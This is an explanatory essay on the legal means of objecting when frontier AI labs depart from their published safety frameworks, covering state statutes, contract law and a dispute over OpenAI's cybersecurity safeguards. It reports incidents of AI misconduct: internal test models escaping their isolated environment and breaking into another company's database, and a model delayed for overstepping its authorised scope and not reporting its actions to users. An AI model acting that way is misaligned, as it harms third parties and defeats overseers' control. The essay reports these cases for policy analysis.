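# Who can object when an AI lab departs from its published safety commitments

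## What is a right to object to a broken safety commitment?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These "labs" publish statements about how they will keep those models safe. A typical statement covers the dangers the lab tests for, how it guards a model against theft, and the conditions for releasing it. Labs began publishing these statements voluntarily, but recent statutes give some of what they publish legal force.

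A departure is conduct that does not match a lab's commitment, from a test finished three days late to a model released with no test at all. An employee, outside evaluator, customer or official often notices. Whether that person can do anything about it is harder to say, partly because people use "right to object" for at least five different things. In the strict sense, it is a legally protected power to contest a departure before someone who must respond. Much of what people call a right to object does not meet that definition.

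### What labs publish

The central document is a lab's safety framework, which sets out how the lab handles the most severe risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) "our voluntary framework" and promises in it, among other things, to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels until it has added enough safeguards.

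Frameworks mix firm promises with soft ones, so anyone who wants to object must first check how firmly the commitment is worded. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts, so a release without such input does not depart from that statement. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. Labs also rewrite their frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, but substantially changed the policy in February 2026. The current version ties promised delays to defined scenarios, including one in which Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors.

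With each major release, a lab also publishes a model safety report, often called a "system card", that describes the tests it ran and what they showed. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra is disputed. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, pointed out that OpenAI had promised in May to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control, and that the card contained no tiers. OpenAI had tested the model under a different internal framework that had no loss-of-control category. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI replied it was "confident" it complied with the law. Outsiders therefore often first spot a departure in a safety report. A report can also create new commitments. For example, Anthropic promises either to keep to a risk report's description of a safeguard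 or to report the deviation.

Pledges to governments are usually broader and vaguer. Companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the first of them in 2023, agreed to internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for all major public releases of new models within scope. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. A low score is only weak evidence of a broken promise, because the researchers counted only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and most of the pledges included no promise to disclose. The paper gives stronger evidence that nobody had set up a way to check whether companies kept the pledges.

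The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for more checking. The signatories agreed to four layers of control, including an independent external auditor. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

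Finally, a company charter states what the lab is for. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. It was always going to be hard to hold OpenAI to this promise because the company left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, found no mention of stepping aside for another project in the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026.

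### Five things people call a right to object

The weakest right to object is the freedom to criticise. Anyone may say in public that a lab has broken its word, as the Midas Project did. OpenAI chose to reply, but a lab owes its critics neither an answer nor a correction. Employees and evaluators with inside knowledge have less of this freedom than outsiders who know less, because they usually owe the lab confidentiality. Anthropic has loosened this restriction somewhat by its own policy. It promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff raising safety concerns, and it lets the outside reviewers of its risk reports publish their disagreements as long as they reveal nothing confidential.

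Protection from retaliation bars the lab from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing the objector. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists which employees California's AI safety statute, SB 53, protects and whom they may report to. SB 53 also requires a lab to run an internal channel through which risk staff can report anonymously and reach the company's leaders. None of this requires the lab to stop what it is doing. It could keep the researcher in her job, pass her report to its leaders and release the model anyway, while complying with all of these protections.

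A right to complain to an authority gives the objection an official recipient, such as California's attorney general or the European AI Office, which runs an online tool for whistleblowers. The lab has to respond only once the authority opens an inquiry or goes to court, so the complaint's value depends heavily on the authority's staffing and willingness to act. An internal complaint can require more of a company than a complaint to an authority does by itself. Anthropic, for example, commits to promptly investigate every staff report of noncompliance with its policy, correct any noncompliance it substantiates, and update its board every quarter. On paper, this gives Anthropic a duty to reply, but Anthropic wrote that duty itself and also judges the complaints.

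A lab can't safely ignore an objector who has a right to sue, because a defendant that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had knowingly released unsafe products. In September he asked the court for a temporary order to stop the company developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). OpenAI has to respond to the request, but it would have to stop only if a judge granted the order.

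Many people think of objecting as a power to stop a release or delay it until the holder of the power is satisfied. Apart from courts and some regulators, those who hold that power are mostly the lab's own executives and directors. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other labs' models already pose, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. Anthropic's outside reviewers are asked to comment publicly within 30 days, but they cannot delay a release.

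### Why the date of an objection matters

Before release, a lab can easily act on an objection. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. In that case the lab objected to its own model. Outsiders seldom get the chance to object before release because they seldom know about a problem in time. The US state laws require a lab to publish its safety report before or when it deploys the model, so an outsider may first read about a missing test on launch day.

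When a commitment covers how a lab handles a model internally, an objection raised just before release may already be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally, one of them unreleased, had escaped their isolated environment and broken into a database belonging to another company, Hugging Face. The public had never had access to the versions involved, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

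During deployment, an objection can still be contemporaneous, meaning that the lab can still stop or correct the departure. It can run the missing test, restrict the model or withdraw it. But correction becomes more disruptive each week as customers build products on the model, and any problem the test would have caught remains undetected. The Midas Project's complaint came during this period, in September, and covered GPT-6 Astra as well as models that OpenAI had released in June and July. OpenAI could still publish the missing tiers, but people had already relied on the older models without them.

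After harm, an objection can bring compensation, a penalty or a better rule for next time. It cannot bring the test back. The same is true of departures that hurt nobody. On its page of policy updates Anthropic (2026) still carries its admission from October 2024 that one round of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. The company judged the risk minimal and said the extra days had made the tests better, which is plausible. Its remedy was to lengthen the interval to six months. An employee who had objected on the day of the deadline could have argued for a different remedy, and by October there was nothing left to argue about except the wording of the next policy. (Delay can also cost an objector the legal claim itself, through time limits and related doctrines.)

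### Who may go to court

Whether a private person can turn an objection into a lawsuit depends on two legal ideas. One is a private right of action, which lets private people, and not only the government, sue under a statute. Without that right, someone with solid proof that a lab broke the statute still has no claim under it.

SB 53 contains an example of each arrangement. A large lab that fails to follow its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but under the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, a civil action for the penalty can be "brought only by the Attorney General". Customers, evaluators and watchdogs therefore cannot sue for it. An employee who suffers retaliation can bring their own lawsuit. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes this as a private right of action with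 fee-shifting, meaning that the lab may have to pay the employee's legal costs. Beyond those costs, the employee can get a court order but not damages, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

Standing is the stake a person must show before a court will hear the claim. US federal courts look for a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could put right, while state courts apply tests of their own. Alarm is not an injury, however well founded, and neither is expertise. A company that paid for a tested model and received an untested one has something to point to. A member of the public who read about it in the news probably does not. (The company may not need a private right of action either, if its claim rests on its contract with the lab.)

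Standing is poorly suited to safety commitments. Labs make these commitments to prevent rare and very large harms, so when an objection would do the most good, usually nobody has yet suffered an injury that a court would recognise. Once somebody has, standing is easy to show, but the objection comes too late to prevent that injury.

### An example with four objectors

An invented case helps compare the people who might object. A large lab in California writes in its safety framework that an outside evaluator will test every new model before release. It repeats the promise on the web page where it sells businesses access to its models. On 1 March 2027 it releases a new model that no outside evaluator has tested. It has not amended the framework, and no accident follows.

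The promise is firmer than most real ones. The closest real example is the 2023 pledge of external red-teaming. Anthropic's current policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

| Who | Learns of the departure | Days from release | How |
|---|---|---|---|
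| Safety researcher, employed by the lab to assess severe risks | 22 February 2027 | 7 before | Sees a launch plan with no outside test in it |
| Auditor, an evaluation organisation with a contract to test the lab's models | 8 March 2027 | 7 after | Reads the model's safety report, having assumed that another evaluator did the work |
| Business customer, which built the model into its own product in March | 1 June 2027 | 92 after | Checks the lab's promises in a yearly review of suppliers |
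| California's attorney general | 1 October 2027 | 214 after | Receives a complaint from a member of the public |

The auditor and the customer could have learned of the missing test on launch day by reading the safety report, which the lab published on 1 March. Of the four, only the researcher knows while the lab can still delay the release, and SB 53 protects her job but gives her no power over the launch. The attorney general, who alone can seek the penalty for breaking the framework, learns of the missing test seven months after the model went on sale.

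## When is a lab bound by what it has published?

A promise on a lab's website is legally binding only if some rule of law makes it so. The invented lab that released an untested model on 1 March 2027 had promised outside testing both in its safety framework and on the page where it sells access to its models. State statutes require it to follow the framework, but an objector who relies on the sales page has to use older law about contracts and misleading statements.

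### The duty to follow one's own framework

SB 53 has applied in California since 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a large lab "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The penalty clause lists a lab's failure to comply with its own framework as a violation in its own right. The official summary at the head of the act omits the words "comply with", so someone who reads only the summary could mistake SB 53 for a pure disclosure law.

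The framework duty applies to companies that meet two conditions. The company must have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that meets only the computing condition has to publish a basic report with each new model, but needs no framework. Because the revenue condition uses the previous year's figure, a start-up whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 has no framework duty until 2028.

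The framework must cover catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. A risk counts only if the lab's model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. SB 53 therefore doesn't require a framework to include a promise about, say, protecting teenagers' mental health.

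Within that subject, the lab chooses how much to promise. It must describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, pointed out that the bill sets no particular standards for what the lab discloses. If a lab says only that it "may" seek outside input, as OpenAI does, the statute doesn't make that a binding commitment. The lab in the example wrote that an outside evaluator will test every new model, so it broke SB 53 when it released one without a test. The absence of an accident matters only to the size of the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. A lab's lawyers therefore have an obvious reason to prefer "may" to "will" when describing what the lab does.

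New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same four verbs as SB 53 but requires a lab to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. That makes it harder to comply with a framework that only states aspirations. RAISE covers models that a lab develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a Californian lab with customers there must obey both statutes. If the lab in the example sells its new model in New York, it violates both because of the missing test.

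Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports, and parts of it apply from January 2027. But under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the yearly independent audit and the duty to write and comply with a framework both start on 1 January 2028, so the untested release in March 2027 does not breach the Illinois framework duty.

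The European Union uses a lower computing threshold, 10^25 operations, although the European AI Office can exempt a model above it or include one below it. The AI Act requires labs to assess and reduce the most serious risks from these models. A separate Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, sets out how to do this. According to METR, a signatory must write a safety and security framework, send it to the AI Office, implement it and keep it up to date. Meta has not signed, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

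An outsider will find the European duty harder to use. The signatory gives its full framework to the AI Office and has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce risk, so the public may be unable to compare the lab's conduct with what it wrote. The duty also has less direct legal force, because the Act is binding law while the Code is a way of showing compliance with it. A lab that departs from its framework weakens its evidence of compliance but does not necessarily break the Act. However, the Code also asks signatories to engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, except where the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". A European regulator could question a lab that skipped this evaluation, even if the lab had never promised one.

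Like California, New York and Illinois give outsiders no right to sue over a broken framework, and their statutes expressly provide this. But all three states' statutes provide that their duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so an outsider who had a claim before these statutes still has it.

### False and misleading statements

A lab can also be liable for what it says about its safety work, even if it has followed its framework. SB 53 prohibits labs from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large labs from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. New York and Illinois have the same rules. The first prohibition also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clauses in all three statutes apply only to large ones.

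The prohibition does not apply to a statement that the lab made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. California legislators added this exception late, as one of several changes that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed to opponents' concerns. The lab must meet both conditions. An executive who sincerely believed that an evaluator had tested the model, but hadn't asked anyone, acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably.

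In the running example, these rules give a less obvious answer than the duty to comply does. "An outside evaluator will test every new model" is a promise about the future, so it was not false when published if the lab meant it. SB 53 also requires the safety report to summarise how far outside evaluators took part. If the lab discloses in its 1 March report that none did, the report is accurate. But from 1 March the lab is telling customers something untrue on its sales page about a model already on sale, and it will struggle to call that reasonable when its own safety report contradicts it.

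General consumer law covers a much wider range of statements. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, the doctrine against conduct that endangers the community at large. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments, that these assurances were misleading, and that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

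The second allegation suggests how a policy that nobody outside the lab has seen can matter in court. If a lab tells the public that it keeps strict control of its tests, evidence that it ignored its own rules for those tests helps to show that the statement was untrue. The state does not have to show that the assurance appeared in a safety framework, or link it to 50 deaths. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI has replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

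Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act similarly prohibits deceptive business practices, and only the Commission can enforce it. Some state consumer laws also let customers sue if they have lost money or property.

### Contract and related claims

A private person who wants to enforce the promise itself will usually start with contract law. A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration, which is whatever each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. The person suing must also show a breach and, to recover more than token damages, a loss.

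Published statements often fail as offers because courts read most of them as advertising or descriptions of policy, but some do succeed. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), an English company had advertised a £100 reward to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. The Court of Appeal made the company pay because the promise was definite and the advertisement told readers how to earn the money. A Californian case more closely resembles a lab publishing commitments on its website. The University of California had stated, on a website among other places, that a fee for professional students would stay the same throughout their enrolment, and then raised it. In *Kashmiri v. Regents of the University of California* (2007), the state's Court of Appeal held the university to its statement, even though it had also warned in general terms that fees might change.

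The people who won those cases had given something in return. Carlill bought and used the product, and the students enrolled and paid. Someone who only reads a safety framework has given the lab nothing. The business customer in the example has paid, but it must still show that the promise of outside testing is part of what it bought. Commercial contracts commonly contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which only the signed terms count. If the lab's terms include one and don't refer to the sales page, the promise on that page probably isn't part of the contract.

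Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable without consideration. California courts require a clear and unambiguous promise, actual reliance that was reasonable and foreseeable, and resulting harm. The invented lab's promise is clear enough, but a framework saying that the lab "may" seek outside input would not be. The customer would have more trouble showing actual reliance, because it built the model into its product in March and checked the lab's promises in June. Unless somebody at the company had read the page before March, the promise did not influence the purchase. An internal email from February that gave outside testing as a reason to choose this lab would be strong evidence of reliance.

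A person can sometimes enforce a contract between two other parties as a third-party beneficiary. Suppose that the lab had signed a contract with an evaluator to test the new model, and then released the model without the test. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), a customer could sue on that contract only if the customer would in fact benefit from it. A motivating purpose of the lab and the evaluator must also have been to provide that benefit, and the lawsuit must fit the contract's objectives and both parties' reasonable expectations.

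The facts of *Goonewardene* are bad news for the customer. An employee had sued the payroll company that her employer used, arguing that she was the one who benefited from correct payroll. The court refused, because the employer had hired the company to help with its own obligations. A lab would say the same about an evaluator: customers may be safer because of the test, but the lab bought it to manage its own risks. (Many commercial contracts also state that no outsider may enforce them.)

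The table shows where each claim is most likely to fail. The last column assumes that the lab had signed a testing contract with an evaluator.

| Claimant | Breach of contract | Promissory estoppel | Third-party beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Loss: the missing test has cost her nothing | Harm: same difficulty, even if she took the job because of the promise | Purpose: the signatories did not aim to benefit staff |
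| Auditor | Breach: its contract may not guarantee it a test of every model | Reliance: it changed no plans because of the promise | Purpose: another evaluator's contract was not meant to benefit it |
| Business customer | Terms: an "entire agreement" clause may exclude the sales page | Reliance: it may not have read the page before it bought access | Purpose: the lab wanted to manage its own risks |
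| Member of the public | Acceptance and consideration: the reader gave nothing in return | Reliance: the reader did nothing because of the promise | Purpose: benefit to the public was a side effect |

The customer has the best chance of enforcing the promise, and could easily improve it by having the promise written into its contract. For everyone else, these doctrines are a poor substitute for a statute, because they protect people who made a bargain or changed their plans because of the promise, and most of the people a safety commitment protects did neither.

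### Signed agreements with governments

A pledge signed by a government becomes a contract only if the parties intend to create legal obligations and, normally, the government gives something in return. The White House Accord of September 2026, which President Trump called morally binding, looks weak on both counts. An agreement that a lab makes to settle a lawsuit or get past a review is more binding. In October 2025, OpenAI gave California's attorney general safety undertakings in a memorandum of understanding while he was reviewing its change of corporate structure. The most binding kind is a settlement that a judge turns into a court order, because a company that disobeys it risks contempt of court.

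Even when the government can enforce an agreement, the people the agreement protects often can't. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug manufacturers had signed agreements with the federal government that capped the prices they charged certain clinics. A county that ran such clinics sued, alleging overcharges. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the agreements only repeated duties from a statute, and Congress had given the clinics no right to sue under that statute. If a lab signed a federal agreement that only restated its duties under a federal AI statute, and that statute gave private parties no right to sue, a court would probably reject a claim by the lab's customers too.

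A contract with a government can also remove a duty. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a lab and a federal body. If a defence agency's contract required a lab to deliver a model before any outside evaluator could finish testing it, the lab could argue that the contract overrode its framework for that delivery. The act does not define "strictly", but the word presumably excludes contracts that only make compliance inconvenient. Outsiders may be unable to check whether a conflict exists, because the contract's terms may be secret.

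### How a lab may change its framework

A lab that no longer wants to keep a commitment can usually rewrite it. Under SB 53, a lab must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois have adopted the same rule. The lab does not need anyone's approval, and the statutes set no standard for the justification, so a lab might only need to point out that its competitors do not follow the same practice.

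The 30 days run from the modification, so the lab does not have to warn anyone in advance. Suppose the invented lab had deleted its testing promise on 20 February 2027, released the model on 1 March and published the new framework on 22 March. On launch day its website would still have promised an outside test. The lab would argue that it had complied with the framework then in force. An attorney general could answer that the statute requires a lab to publish the same framework that it complies with, so a secret amendment has no effect until it is published. The attorney general could add that the lab misled the public by leaving the old text online. The claim that the lab misled the public looks strong, but the wording of SB 53 does not settle whether a secret amendment can take effect before publication.

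An amendment helps the lab much less if it comes after the departure. If the lab broke a promise on 1 March and deleted it on 10 March, it still failed to comply on 1 March, and nothing in SB 53 allows a later version to cure an earlier violation. In 2024, before SB 53 existed, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval after missing a deadline by three days. If a large lab did the same today with a deadline in its statutory framework, the new interval would apply to future tests and the missed deadline would remain a violation, though probably a minor one.

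The safety researcher, who learns of the launch plan a week before release, therefore faces an awkward choice. If she objects at once, the lab can commission the test, but it can also delete the promise and release the model lawfully. If she waits until 1 March, the lab will already have broken its promise, and it will be too late to test the model before release. For safety, she should still object early, because the lab at least has to decide knowingly and must publicly explain any change to the framework.

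Contract law can be stricter about notice. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had told its managers that it would keep a job-security policy as long as its business conditions did not change materially, but it later ended the policy anyway. The California Supreme Court held that an employer may end such an open-ended policy after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits that employees have already earned. If a court applied similar reasoning to a customer whose contract included outside testing, the lab would have to give notice before it dropped the tests, and an explanation 30 days later would not be enough.

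A lab can make large changes to its published commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, replacing a general commitment to pause with narrower promises to delay. Anthropic argues that a lab that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace.

That argument has some force, since a pause by one company does not stop the others. The objection is that competition was predictable. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a lab has the most to lose by pausing. If a lab can withdraw the promise for that reason, outsiders should not have relied on it much. The regular risk reports that Anthropic now promises give outsiders more information than before, but they do not commit the company to stopping if it finds a danger.

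SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic withdrew what was probably its most important safety promise. If the policy containing that promise was Anthropic's framework under the statute, the change was surely material, and Anthropic had to publish the new text and a justification. It published both. A lab can therefore withdraw such a promise and still comply fully with the amendment rule. If Anthropic had kept the promise until that day, there was also no departure for anyone to contest.

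It is unclear whether SB 53 covered the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary, and in December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the statute. Anthropic presumably believes it has a legal duty to comply only with the separate document. The opposing argument is that SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The policy fits that description rather well. If labs may choose which document counts, they can keep their ambitious promises out of the enforceable one. The prohibition on misleading statements would still apply to both documents.

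Older law would not have helped someone hold Anthropic to the pause, either. An engineer who had turned down a better-paid job because of that promise, for example, could show that she relied on it and lost money, which is more than most outsiders could show. But Anthropic had revised the policy before, including in 2024, and a court would ask whether she could reasonably expect this part of it to be permanent.

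### Has federal law displaced the state statutes?

As of early December 2026, no federal order, court ruling or statute has displaced SB 53, RAISE or SB 315. Federal law overrides, or pre-empts, conflicting state law under the US Constitution. Pre-emption normally takes an act of Congress or an agency regulation authorized by Congress. The main attempts of the past year have been weaker than either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a legislative framework from the White House and a proposed agency statement.

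President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 instructed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. Such an order directs federal officials and leaves state statutes in force. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the Commission has no power to pre-empt state law.

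Lawsuits are the more serious threat, and Colorado shows that they can matter even without a judgment. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 act, which was broader than SB 53, and the state replaced it with a milder law before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast mentions no similar suit against California, New York or Illinois. The Justice Department has since folded its AI task force into a larger one, announced on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the larger task force will coordinate the department's civil lawsuits on AI, so a challenge to SB 53 remains possible.

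Congress could settle the matter but has moved away from doing so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House bill that came closest to a single national standard in 2026 was the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a plan to make the federal standard a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive.

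The midterm elections make the gentler version more likely. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may still move faster than Congress. But at a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, was still criticising a proposed three-year bar on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, the technology industry's representative, replied that companies need one consistent standard across all 50 states.

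States can also choose to accept compliance with federal rules in place of their own. Illinois must look for federal rules on incident reporting and independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent to its own. Once Illinois has designated such a rule, a lab can declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and Illinois will treat the lab as complying with SB 315 to the extent that it follows that rule. A lab that makes this declaration and then breaks the federal rule has violated SB 315. California allows a similar substitution, but only for incident reports, so a lab there would still have to follow its own framework.

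Pre-emption would leave labs bound by some of what they have published. The July version of the FRONTIER Act expressly preserved state laws that apply to businesses in general. If Congress had passed it, California might have lost the power to enforce a framework under SB 53, but it could still have sued OpenAI for misleading the public about its tests.

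## Who decides whether a commitment was broken?

The lab usually decides first, since it wrote the framework, ran the tests, and reports on whether it complied. In California a court can overrule the lab, but only if the attorney general sues over the framework. Everyone else can only argue that the lab broke its commitment, as the Midas Project did in February 2026, five weeks after the state's SB 53 took effect.

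On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that can work through long programming tasks. Within days the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53, California's new AI safety law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the complaint as a possible first test of the statute. The complaint depended on one line of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

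### The disputed line

The Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of dangerous capability, including cybersecurity, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI lists the safeguards it will require at each threshold. For High cybersecurity, they include safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. If such a model were also good at hacking, and OpenAI's staff used it throughout the company, it might get past the controls around it.

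OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the rating as a precaution. The model had passed OpenAI's preset marks on three sets of tests. In one set, which simulated attacks on computer networks, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the rating on X (Fortune, 2026).

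To conclude that OpenAI broke SB 53, the Midas Project needs five premises. OpenAI's public reply disputes only the second.

| Premise | Evidence | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework | Large labs must comply with their own frameworks | It is "confident" that it complies with SB 53 |
| The framework requires misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in cybersecurity and in large-scale internal use | The list of safeguards beside the High threshold | The model must also have long-range autonomy |
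| GPT-5.3-Codex counts as High | OpenAI's own rating | Agrees, as a precaution |
| OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale | OpenAI's engineers used early versions to debug its training and manage its launch | No dispute reported |
| OpenAI did not have the safeguards in place | OpenAI concedes that its internal monitoring, which does not block actions as they happen, would be inadequate for a formal safeguards report | The framework did not require them |

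The Midas Project also made two fallback arguments. It said that even if autonomy matters, OpenAI cannot prove that the model lacks it, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

### OpenAI's reading and the case against it

OpenAI answered the main argument in a note near the end of the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this ability, according to substitute tests and the judgement of internal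 experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group.

The framework gives this reading some support. The phrase "in conjunction with" comes from its description of the risk, which concerns a model that has both abilities. Under the framework, OpenAI is also supposed to choose safeguards by first working out how the harm could occur. If the harm requires autonomy, a model without autonomy arguably doesn't need the safeguard.

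But the rest of the framework favours the Midas Project. Under a separate entry on long-range autonomy, if a model with that ability is High in any category, OpenAI's potential response is to require a report on misalignment safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, the disputed line under cybersecurity adds very little to that entry. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that a misaligned model would be safe. That suggests OpenAI should have made this argument in a safeguards report, rather than using it as a reason not to produce one.

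Several outsiders found no ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said so on X, and Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Mowshowitz reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the company's explanations and found them unconvincing. All of them were reacting to a dispute already under way, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, gave much the same reading as the Midas Project ten months before the dispute. It listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, though it added "probably".

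Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it must explain why the model counts as lacking long-range autonomy, and the evidence in its system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy.

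With evidence like this, the answer depends on who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule High out, but treated it as below the threshold for autonomy because the ability had not been demonstrated. Mowshowitz argues that the cybersecurity rule should apply to both, and it is hard to see why it shouldn't. In the system card, OpenAI gave no reason for the difference, and a precautionary rule is most useful for an ability that nobody can yet measure well.

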